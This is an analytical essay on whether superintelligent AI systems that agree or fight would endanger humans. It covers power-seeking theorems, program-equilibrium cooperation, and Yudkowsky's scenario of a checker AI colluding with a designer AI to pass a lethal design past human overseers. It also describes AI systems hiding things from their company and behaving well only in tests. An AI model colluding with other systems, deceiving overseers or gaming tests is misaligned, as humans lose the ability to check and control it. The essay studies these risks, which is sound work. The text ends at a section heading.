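# Whether Agreement or Conflict Between Superintelligent AI Systems Endangers Humans Whatever They Agree On

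## The claim and its versions

A superintelligent system is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence similarly in *Superintelligence Strategy*. There may well be many such systems, with different owners and goals, because several developers are trying to build one and anyone who has a system's software can copy it. Writers on the danger to humans often picture a single system, and researchers have paid much less attention to what several might do to one another and to the people around them. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 published classifications of AI risks and found risks from several interacting AI systems in only 7% of them.

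Some writers think the outlook for humans is bad whether superintelligent AI systems agree or fight. If the systems agree, they divide up the future among themselves, and humans have no say over the land, energy and materials they need to live. If the systems fight, humans are caught in the fighting. On this view, it hardly matters what the systems agree on.

Each half of this argument has a gap. A deal can exclude people without harming them. When two neighbours split the cost of a fence, for example, they leave out the rest of the street, but nobody there is worse off. Similarly, a fight hurts bystanders only if it reaches them. Writers usually fill the gap with an assumption about the systems' goals, which some state more openly than others.

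*Care* is the weight that an AI system's own goals give to human welfare. The word implies no feeling, and it excludes anything a system does for humans only because doing so serves its other goals. A shopkeeper who is polite only to keep his customers does not care about them in this sense. A system is *aligned* if its goals give human welfare the weight its developers intended, and *misaligned* otherwise. Alignment does not guarantee care for all humans, because developers may intend a system to weigh the welfare of one country's citizens and ignore everyone else's.

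*Leverage* is what humans can withhold from an AI system, such as electricity, chips, repairs or access to courts, or the losses they can impose on it, such as by switching it off. An *outsider* is anyone affected by an agreement or a fight without being a party to it, which here usually means humans. An agreement can hurt outsiders without mentioning them. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a blog post by Bayesian Investor on artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives the example of waste heat. Every running AI system produces some, and with enough systems the warming would restrict biological life on Earth, even if none of them intended harm.

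With these terms the claim splits into three versions:

- Strong: great power alone makes AI systems callous, so any agreement or conflict between them endangers humans.
- Conditional: great power together with little care is enough to endanger humans, whatever the terms of the agreement.
- Weak: danger to humans is the default, but the terms of the agreement can avert it.

Each version would take different evidence to refute. One convincing case of a vastly powerful system that still cared about humans would refute the strong version. It would not affect the conditional version, which covers only systems that care little about humans. A critic of that version has to show such systems reaching an agreement under which humans do tolerably well, perhaps because humans still hold some leverage. The weak version already allows for such agreements, so its critics have to argue either that danger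 is not the default or that no terms would help.

Researchers disagree about whether danger is the default. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he knows of no particularly compelling argument that AI systems end up by default with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. He does think the suggestive arguments make this outcome plausible and justify a lot of work to prevent it. According to Wiblin, most people in AI safety expect AI systems to end up with such goals unless developers make a massive effort to prevent it.

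Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, makes a claim that is easy to confuse with the strong version. He argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it will confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks the usual focus on "rogue" systems that escape control has misled people. The strong version is about how power affects the systems' own goals. Nielsen's argument doesn't support it, because his concern is what anyone could do with so much power, which would apply even if the systems were perfectly obedient.

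### Yudkowsky's points 34 and 35

Eliezer Yudkowsky made an influential case for the claim in two short paragraphs of *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists 43 reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. The two paragraphs, points 34 and 35, reject as unworkable the scheme of building many AI systems and letting them hold each other in check.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes work on emerging technologies, defends that scheme. It wants a variety of AI systems to reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution, and it most wants to avoid a single AI that dominates the world. Its *Welcome New Players* warns that the mere expectation of such a takeover could push a nuclear-armed military to strike first.

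In point 34 Yudkowsky asserts that humans cannot take part in coordination schemes between superintelligences, for example because humans cannot reason reliably about the code of such systems. (Without that ability, humans have no good way to check whether a system will keep its side of a bargain.) He then pictures humanity alongside 20 superintelligences with different utility functions, or rankings of how good each possible outcome is. He thinks the obvious equilibrium is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no party can do better by changing course alone.

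Read strictly, this is a claim about who belongs to the coalition. Yudkowsky does not say in point 34 what the 20 systems then do to humans. To conclude that exclusion leads to catastrophe, he also needs to assume that the systems give human welfare almost no weight and that what they want competes with what humans need. He does not argue for either premise there, but in his preamble he asks readers to take two older theses as given. The *orthogonality* thesis is that a system of any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal. The *instrumental convergence* thesis is that almost any final goal gives a system reason to gather resources and to remove whatever might stop it.

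Orthogonality counts against the strong version of the claim. If high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, it is compatible with caring about humans, so a system's power alone doesn't determine whether it endangers them. Yudkowsky accepts this. He writes that people who had a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, but he thinks nobody is on course to do it in time and on the first try that matters. He also sets a low bar for alignment, since he would call the problem solved if there were any survivors. He therefore holds the conditional version of the claim and predicts that the systems people actually build will care too little about humans.

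In point 35, Yudkowsky asserts that playing AI systems off against each other, for instance by having one check another's work, stops working once the systems can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, or about what that code probably is. He writes that "any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent."

In his example, humans ask one AI system to design nanotechnology (machinery at the molecular scale) and another to check the designs for danger. Unknown to them, the designer's only goal is to fill the universe with staples, and the checker's is to fill it with paperclips. The designer cannot work out the checker's goal, so it commits itself to sharing half the universe with any agent that checks its designs, provided the designs get through. The checker verifies this commitment and approves them, and the humans believe an independent inspector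 has found the designs safe.

Yudkowsky adds a cruder variant for readers who distrust such commitments. The designer hides the code of a new superintelligence inside the design. A superhuman checker, unlike the humans, can see that this joint successor will divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

Both variants depend on the systems being misaligned from the start. A checker that wants paperclips would gain by approving a lethal design in exchange for half the universe. A checker that gave real weight to human welfare would lose by approving it, so the designer would have to offer terms that kept humans alive. Point 35 also depends on how capable the systems are. Yudkowsky explicitly excludes human-level intelligences from the verified deal, so the argument does not apply to every pair of AI systems that might check each other. How superintelligent systems could verify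 such a promise is a separate question.

Even people who share much of Yudkowsky's worry have doubts about this step. In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team published their views on his list, without attribution, as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). The claim that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over was among the points they agreed on most, while point 35 was among those that divided them most. On point 34, one member was not convinced that this was an unusually hard case of corrigibility (an AI system's readiness to let humans correct it) for the AI that humans would use to help them. The comment suggests that humans who cannot read a superintelligence's code might have their own system that can, in which case the question is whether that system stays correctable. These are the opinions of eight people at one company, so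 they show little more than that the step is contested.

Bayesian Investor, responding to both the Foresight Institute and Yudkowsky, expects something between their positions and cannot tell which is closer to the truth. The AI systems might keep each other in check and still treat humans the way an unchecked government treats subjects it has little need for. But humans might keep enough negotiating power to get some of their values into whatever goals the systems settle on. The post compares humans to cats, which have done remarkably well at getting people to feed them, pet them and often pay for their medical care, but have no say when people cooperate to spay them.

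### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Researchers who study interacting AI systems do not assume that agreement between them is bad. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways a group of AI systems can fail, and two of them are failures to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents share a goal but their actions are incompatible. For example, driving on either side of the road is safe only if everyone picks the same side. Hammond and colleagues tested a version of this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They trained one on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

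*Conflict* happens when agents with different but overlapping goals reach a wasteful outcome. More exactly, the outcome is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that another outcome would have made at least one party better off and none worse off. War and overfishing both fit this definition. An everyday example is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If everyone's assistant did this, nobody could get a table.

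*Collusion* is unwanted cooperation. After German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing sellers. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted in ways that kept prices high for drivers.

Hammond and colleagues define collusion as unwanted cooperation, so collusion is bad by definition, but it doesn't follow that agreements in general are bad. Two sellers' AI systems that share forecasts to keep prices up are colluding, while two systems that share forecasts to prevent a power cut are not, because people want that cooperation. Hammond and colleagues also say that AI systems could help resolve conflicts by searching a wider range of settlements, monitoring agreements or mediating. But they leave the benefits of multi-agent systems almost entirely aside, so the number of failures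 they list doesn't show how often cooperation between AI systems does harm.

Miscoordination is probably the least of the three worries for superintelligent systems. Hammond and colleagues expect it to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse as the systems become more capable, because they come from the agents' goals. The definition of conflict counts only the parties' own gains and losses, not those of outsiders. Two AI systems that divided up humanity's farmland without wasting any of it would therefore not be in conflict, though from the human side they would be colluding.

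### The four cases

Whether the systems agree or fight is a separate question from whether they care about humans, so there are four cases, each with its own problem.

| | The systems care about humans | The systems do not care about humans |
|---|---|---|
| The systems agree | Whose idea of human welfare goes into the terms, and can humans still correct it later? | Does human leverage, or anything else, secure humans a tolerable place under the terms? |
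| The systems fight | Why would they fight at all, and how far would they go to spare humans? | Can humans survive a fight in which neither side counts their losses? |

According to the strong version, the left-hand column is empty, because no system that powerful would go on caring. Someone who holds the conditional version need not take a position on the left-hand column, but expects disaster in both right-hand cells. Someone who holds the weak version thinks the upper right cell can turn out well or badly, depending on the terms of the agreement.

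The lower left cell describes a real possibility. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning AI agents with different people does not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. Two systems could each care about humans in general but care more about their owners.

Many situations fall between the cells. A system can care about humans to different degrees, and rival systems might compete for years through trade or politics without fighting or reaching a settlement. One system might also care about humans while the other does not. Humans would then have something like an advocate in the negotiations, and the outcome would depend heavily on how strong that advocate was and how much it would give up for them.

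## Does power alone make an AI system disregard humans?

According to the strong version of the claim, enough power makes any AI system callous. The usual argument for fearing very capable systems is a different one:

1. A system of any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal.
2. Almost any open-ended goal (one the system could always achieve a little more of) gives it a reason to gather resources and protect itself.
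3. Humans live on resources that the system could use, and they might get in its way.
4. The system's goals give human welfare no weight.
5. So if the system is able to take what humans live on, it will.

Power enters the argument only in the last step, where it enables the system to take resources. The disregard comes from the assumption that the system gives human welfare no weight. A system that wanted humans to do well would count their deaths as a loss, and more power wouldn't change that. Defending the strong version of the argument would require showing that power itself removes concern for humans from a system's goals.

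### Intelligence and final goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard version of the steps about goals and resources in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A system could use that skill to pursue almost any goal, including counting the grains of sand on an island.

Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent system would not necessarily work out what is right and then do it. Even if some moral facts motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a system could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a twinge next Wednesday. This may well be irrational,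 but it need not make him any worse at planning.

Bostrom limits the orthogonality thesis to what is logically possible, which leaves open how hard it would be to build a superintelligence that respects humans. He thought an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. The pessimists' case rests much more on this engineering claim than on orthogonality.

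Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain subgoals serve many final goals. They include gathering resources, staying in existence, and keeping one's final goals as they are. The last of these is useful because an agent that stops wanting something will probably stop working for it. A system that cares about humans therefore has a reason to go on caring, and greater capability should help it protect that goal from tampering.

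He does list exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of trading partners, or drop a goal that takes up a lot of storage and will hardly ever affect what it does. So a system might conceivably give up its care for humans as part of a deal with another system. But its current goals would count that as a real loss, so it would require something in return.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

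In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to express instrumental convergence mathematically. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent making one choice after another. The model has states, actions, and fixed probabilities for which state follows each action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible over time. The power of a state is, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over the reward functions it might have.

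A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a robot can either be shut down at once or keep running and settle in one of three rooms. Only the end state matters, and the four end states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, or three-quarters, the optimal policy is to avoid shutdown. This is because three of the four end states require the robot to keep running, not because anyone gave it a wish to survive.

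The general argument relies on swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown best, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and one of the rooms makes that room best. Each reward function that makes shutdown best therefore has a counterpart that makes staying on best, so staying on is best under at least half of all the reshuffled versions.

The theorem extends this to any environment where the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking (2026)* restates it, the action leading to the larger set of futures then tends to be optimal, whatever the agent's discount rate (how much less it values later rewards) and the probabilities one first assigns to the reward functions. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), increased the bound from half to three-quarters for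 one toy environment. It also raises the possibility that only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

"Tend to" has a narrow meaning here. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner says that optimal policies tend to take an action when that action is optimal for most reward functions. He derives this tendency from symmetries in the environment, without assuming that machines have human-like urges.

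The theorem has limits that matter for the strong version. It describes optimal policies, and real systems may learn policies that are far from optimal, though a later chapter of Turner's thesis extends the theory to learned policies. It also counts reshuffled reward functions, but developers don't choose goals by shuffling. A developer trying to build a system that accepts shutdown might or might not arrive at one of the exceptions.

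In the theorem, "power" means having options, not having power over people. The robot in the example harms nobody by staying on, and a system that cared about humans would often want to keep its options open too, just as a doctor wants to keep access to the hospital. To conclude that disaster follows, one must also assume that the agent keeps its options open in ways that harm humans and that its goals give no weight to that harm.

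Turner and colleagues show in their theorem that agents with many different goals have reason to seek power. The strong version needs a separate argument that having power makes an agent stop caring about humans.

Even the step about resources assumes that the system's goals are open-ended. A superintelligence with limited goals might take a few gigawatts and stop there. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky replies that if an AI built by OpenAI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training AI systems on ever harder problems makes them more tenacious. And a lazy system might find it easiest to build a hard-working one to serve it. This seems a decent case that at least some systems will be ambitious, though it leaves open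 what other goals those systems would have.

### The comparison with powerful people

The idea that power leads to callousness comes from experience with people, and psychologists have tested it. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some students to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead. Of those who had recalled having power, 33% drew the E so that it read correctly from their own side and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the others.

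In *Power, Distress, and Compassion* (2008), Gerben van Kleef and colleagues had pairs of participants tell each other about experiences that had caused them suffering. Listeners with a greater sense of their own power felt less distress and less compassion, which the researchers attributed to a weaker motivation to bond with the other person. But they measured this sense of power and did not create it, so the study can't establish that power caused the difference.

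In another experiment in the paper by Galinsky and colleagues, participants read a message that they knew was sarcastic and judged how its recipient, who lacked their background knowledge, would take it. Those who had recalled a time when they had power were more likely to assume that the recipient would see the sarcasm. Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated this experiment at about 20 sites as part of *Many Labs 3* (2016), a large replication project, and did not find the effect. Their result doesn't test the forehead task directly, but it weakens the general claim that power makes people worse at taking another's point of view.

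Even if both findings were solid, they would give the strong version little support, because two-thirds of the students who recalled having power drew the E so that the other person could read it, and less compassion is not the same as none. Powerful people may be less attentive because they need others less and so take less trouble to please them. An AI system could behave the same way as it becomes more independent, but any good treatment it dropped for that reason would have been like a shopkeeper's politeness to customers, motivated by need rather than care.

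Human psychology may or may not carry over to AI systems. Bostrom thinks a system copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, although copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Language models learn from human writing, so they might also pick up some human habits. Bostrom also warns against assuming that other minds work like ours. His example, taken from Yudkowsky, is an old science fiction magazine cover on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently assumed without question that a giant insect would find her attractive.

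Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight also uses a powerful person as an example, the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, but to make a different point. Yudkowsky is answering people who say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He imagines them enclosing the Sun in solar collectors. Leaving a gap that let sunlight through to Earth would take about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output away from them. The same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he won't send you $77 just because he can spare it. Yudkowsky stresses that he isn't calling Arnault selfish. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky thinks the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. So even on this account, a superintelligence would refuse to leave the gap because nothing it wants depends on life on Earth, not because of its wealth.

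### Would a little care be enough?

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, describes in *But why would the AI kill us?* what he expects from an AI truly indifferent to humans. It could burn the biosphere for fuel to expand a little faster. If it harvested the Sun's energy instead, Earth would freeze. The AI would also have a reason to remove the people who had just built one superintelligence and might build a rival.

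Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them. He thinks humans would be safe from an AI that enjoyed having them around more than it would enjoy whatever it could build from their atoms, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to make one. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) likewise attributes the lethal danger to superintelligences with the wrong goals. So these writers, who are about as pessimistic as anyone in the field, do not hold that power alone makes an AI disregard humans.

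Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, replied in the comments that Soares should have used numbers. He guessed that an AI could increase its resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion by killing humans, and that keeping Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month. Yudkowsky's figure for sunlight falls within that resource range, so the two sides hardly disagree about how little of an AI's resources it would take to keep humans alive.

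They draw different conclusions from this. Christiano argues that sparing humans would take so small a share of an AI's resources that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether it did so. A trillionth of humanity's income is roughly $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment or honouring gods they don't believe in. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would let us be confident a system wouldn't care even that much. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and objected to people who put it at 99%.

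Soares conceded part of this, saying it is moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But he would not count it as survival if the AI replaced humans with an improved imitation. He added that his post was only about an AI that doesn't care at all, so Christiano was arguing about a different question.

Another commenter disputed the point about rival superintelligences, arguing that several AI guards for every human would take few resources compared with feeding the humans. If so, fear of a rival isn't much of a reason to kill people either, at least for a system that already controls everything else.

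Christiano and Soares also argued about where slight care might come from, in the comments on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano used "kindness" to mean being willing to spend a very small share of one's resources on giving weaker beings what they want. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have seen, and he thought they would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources this way. AI systems learn by imitating humans, and their developers reward them for being helpful, so he found it strange to be confident that these systems would end up a million times less kind than humans.

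Soares doubted that such kindness would be of the right sort. For instance, an AI might grant people's wishes and let all but the most careful ruin themselves. Christiano thought this underrated ordinary helpfulness, because someone who sincerely tries to help and sees that the other party hates it will usually try something else. Soares answered that people's wishes are not very consistent, so people might agree to each of a long series of changes and end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. He later doubted that even humans could give power and wisdom to a very alien species in a way that went well for it. A third participant replied that a helper who was unsure could just leave the weaker party alone. Still, the exchange with Christiano moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would warp existing humans instead of killing them.

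Yudkowsky and Soares develop the objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a "partially" aligned system might have only a few human values, distorted by everything else it wants, rather than the full set at a low weight. An AI that liked humans might still alter them, just as people who love nature might eliminate mosquitoes that kill children. Or it might count nearly every living thing as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these examples as illustrations, not forecasts.

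So the dispute is more about how precisely a system would have to care than about how much. The examples show that a vague fondness for humans can go badly wrong, but not how often it would. Christiano's evidence is also thin, since it comes from a single species, and human kindness to animals has obvious gaps. One commenter who loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well wouldn't mind a future with no chickens in it. Another asked why an AI that picked up a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also pick up a trillionth part of spite. Christiano allowed that an AI might have strong preferences that clash with human survival, and disputed only the claim that it would have no preference at all.

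Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people if it took over. He later lowered this to perhaps 20%, and gave a 40% chance that it would kill more than half. He called his numbers extremely rough, and they are mainly evidence that well-informed people who take the danger seriously disagree about it.

Christiano's estimate of what a system would give up by sparing humans also assumes that the system is in no hurry. He thinks the most likely reason for humans to die after an AI takeover is a conflict between powerful AI systems. A lone system would lose almost nothing by delaying a few days, but a system at war could lose a large part of what it is fighting for. A system that would spare humans in peacetime might therefore not care enough to spare them in a war.

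### Can care wear away as a system becomes more capable?

Probably the best argument for the strong version is also in the thread under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. One commenter doubted that kindness would survive in a mind that kept re-examining its values and had the power to act on the results. Such a mind might see no reason to favour existing beings over better ones it could create. It might start out caring somewhat about humans and, after enough thought, replace them.

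In reply, another commenter argued that a system with any kindness would foresee this and steer its own development away from it. The first answered that the change might horrify humans but not the system, because humans don't share its assumptions about how to reflect. Christiano pointed out that the worry, as stated, applies to humans too. It implies that people would abandon almost all their kindness to existing creatures if they thought for long enough, which he doesn't believe.

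Greater capability could destroy care in this way, but only if the care is defined loosely enough for reflection to redirect it to something else. A system whose goal was the welfare of the humans now alive, on terms they would accept, would have no clear reason to drift, and by Bostrom's argument it would have a reason to prevent drift. Nobody has observed a superintelligence reflecting on its values, so the evidence on either side is mostly introspection about what humans would do.

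A system can also seem to turn callous when its goals haven't changed. Imagine an assistant whose only goal is to receive high ratings from its users. While the ratings come from satisfied users, it has every reason to be helpful. Once it can produce the ratings itself, it no longer needs them. An observer would conclude that power had corrupted the assistant, though it never cared about its users. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the general point that humane behaviour in training is weak evidence about what a system would do with far more options. Developers who test a system while it is weak could easily mistake its helpfulness for care, and they might not find out until the system no longer needed them.

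### Trouble that comes from the way developers build AI

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to how developers train and test AI systems. They call the dominant approach solipsistic because it treats the world as unresponsive. They identify three unstated assumptions: that the environment doesn't depend on what the system does, that the world after release will resemble the training data, and that other agents are things to predict and exploit, with no strategies of their own.

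In the Markov decision process behind the power-seeking theorem, too, the probability that one state follows another stays fixed whatever policy the agent follows. In reality, once developers release a system, people, institutions and other AI systems notice what it does and adjust, so these probabilities depend on the system's policy. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a system optimised alone undermines itself as a result, because the harder it exploits a pattern in old data, the more reason everyone else has to change the pattern.

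In one example, hospitals adopt an AI system that reads scans. Junior radiologists learn from its annotations. Senior radiologists get out of practice and catch fewer of the errors the system misses. The system then learns from doctors who have merely confirmed its suggestions. It does its job throughout, but the doctors lose the independent judgement that could have corrected it.

Trivedi and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the reply that a superintelligence could just predict how everyone would react. Releasing a powerful system creates situations that no past data covers, people who expect a prediction may act differently because of it, and the number of possible combinations of responses becomes enormous. Despite these difficulties, a superintelligence might still predict well enough to get what it wants. Trivedi and colleagues add that even perfect prediction would not make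 its decisions legitimate, since people in an open society must be able to challenge decisions that affect them. That gives people a good reason to object, but it wouldn't stop a system that could ignore their objections.

The title can mislead, because Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on good stable arrangements and avoids bad ones, which can include competition. An uncooperative system in this sense need not be indifferent to humans. They say that a system can match its specification perfectly, including its values, and still make things worse once it acts among others that adapt. If they are right, a system's care for humans is not enough to keep humans safe, which is a problem for anyone who expects the left-hand column of the four cases to be safe without further effort.

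In their account, power magnifies a fault that lies in the design. They expect a more capable system to exploit patterns more deeply and so provoke sharper reactions. They propose changes to the design: testing systems against opponents that adapt, building in institutions such as reputation systems, and preserving the human skills needed to oversee AI.

They also consider the objection that a single well-aligned system would be safer than many interacting ones. They reply that a single system would still have to operate among people and other software, and that if its alignment were slightly off, nothing else would be there to catch the error.

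Trivedi and colleagues argue that selection favours cooperation only under certain conditions, such as repeated dealings between partners who can recognise and punish each other, so competition may not weed out uncooperative systems without special design. AI systems often deal anonymously, and their owners can retrain them or hide behind shell companies. In one experiment, language-model agents came to cooperate, but they were playing a repeated game with identifiable partners and fixed rules. In other settings, pricing agents built on language models have settled on prices above the competitive level. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the structure of the game, the training and the starting conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that power alone decides it.

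## How superintelligent systems could reach and keep an agreement

Suppose a company runs two AI systems, A and B, which have different goals and are both hiding something from it. The company offers each system a reward for reporting the other. If both keep quiet, each gets a payoff of 3, measured by its own goals. If only one reports, it gets 5, and the company shuts down the other, which gets 0. If both report, each gets 1.

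| | B keeps quiet | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps quiet | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A reports | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping quiet counts as cooperating with the other system, and reporting counts as defecting. If B keeps quiet, A gets 5 by reporting and 3 by keeping quiet. If B reports, A gets 1 by reporting and 0 by keeping quiet. So whatever B does, A does better by reporting, and B is in the same position. Both report and get 1, although both would have got 3 if they had kept quiet. Promising each other silence beforehand wouldn't help, because each would still gain by breaking the promise.

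The company wants this result. Any plan to control AI systems by playing them off against each other depends on the systems continually failing to cooperate in dilemmas like this one. Yudkowsky thinks such a plan will fail.

### Programs that read each other

In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a computer program to play for it, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. Tennenholtz points out that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. A player can therefore submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

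If both players submit it, the files match and each gets 3. If A switches to any other program, the files no longer match, so B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair is an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz called a *program equilibrium*. It doesn't require a court, repeated dealings or goodwill. The payoffs are unchanged, but each player's program now reacts to any change in the other's.

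Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching to a program that cooperates with a defector. Being able to read each other's code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Cooperation between identical programs is also fragile. Andrew Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy is enough to break it, even though comments don't affect what a program does. Systems from rival developers would differ much more than two such copies.

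A program could instead run the other program and copy whatever it does. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that avoid this problem by sometimes cooperating without running a simulation. Suppose each program does so 5% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every earlier one copies that choice.

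A player that always defects against such a program gets 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, which is much less than it would get by cooperating. Such a program can also handle opponents whose code is hard to interpret, as long as it can run that code. With three players the simple version fails, because each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the simulations multiply without end.

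### Cooperation between different programs

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2014) found a way for programs with different code to cooperate. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. They both find a proof, rather than failing to find one and defecting, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

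Let C be the claim that both programs cooperate. Anyone who reads the two programs can see that if C has a proof, then C is true, because both programs would find the proof and act on it. Now take a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L has a proof, then C is true." The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose L has a proof.
2. Then the fact that L has a proof is itself provable. Combining it with L gives a proof of C.
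3. If C has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so C is true.
4. So if L has a proof, C is true. But that is the sentence L, so these steps have just proved L.
5. Since L has a proof, so does C, by step 2. Both programs find the proof of C and cooperate.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the logic it uses proves only true statements. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different systems of logic.

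Barasz and colleagues thought FairBot too generous, because it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone. In the example above, FairBot would get 3 from such a program when it could have had 5. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

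They defend this with a joke about a cold virus, which could mutate and put you in hospital but doesn't, yet nobody repays it by infecting their friends. They add that one might negotiate with a virus that could predict people's behaviour and mutate accordingly, and that the game would also be different for someone who cared about viruses as much as about friends. Humans whose behaviour didn't depend on what AI systems did would be in much the same position as the virus, unless the systems cared about them.

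The mathematics is secure. Critch proved a version for programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues had a computer check a similar result. But Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will therefore cooperate in such dilemmas. Their model assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code, and finding the proofs might take an impractical amount of computing.

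### How much each system has to see

Real AI systems would probably be much less transparent to each other than the programs in these models. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), list the rarity of full transparency among several obstacles to this kind of cooperation.

Duclaux and colleagues examine what happens when each program has only partial information about the other. If A can replace its program with one that looks the same to B but behaves differently, B's program can't react to the change. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always make such hidden changes, the stable outcomes (leaving aside those in which players choose at random) are the same as in the ordinary game, where neither player reads the other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, therefore, both players defect.

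For example, suppose B can only test A by giving it sample situations and watching what it does. A can behave well in the tests and defect in any situation it recognises as real. Humans have the same problem when they test AI systems, and superintelligent systems would have to solve it before they could rely on tests of each other.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated a population drawn from eight simple programs, in which programs that scored well became more common. When the programs could read each other completely, every population they tried ended up cooperating. Cooperation fell as they reduced transparency, except in narrow ranges at the low end, where it rose. This suggests that cooperation depends heavily on how much two systems can learn about each other. But the programs were a few lines long, while a modern AI system is a neural network with billions of numerical settings that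 nobody wrote by hand.

### Merging two systems into one

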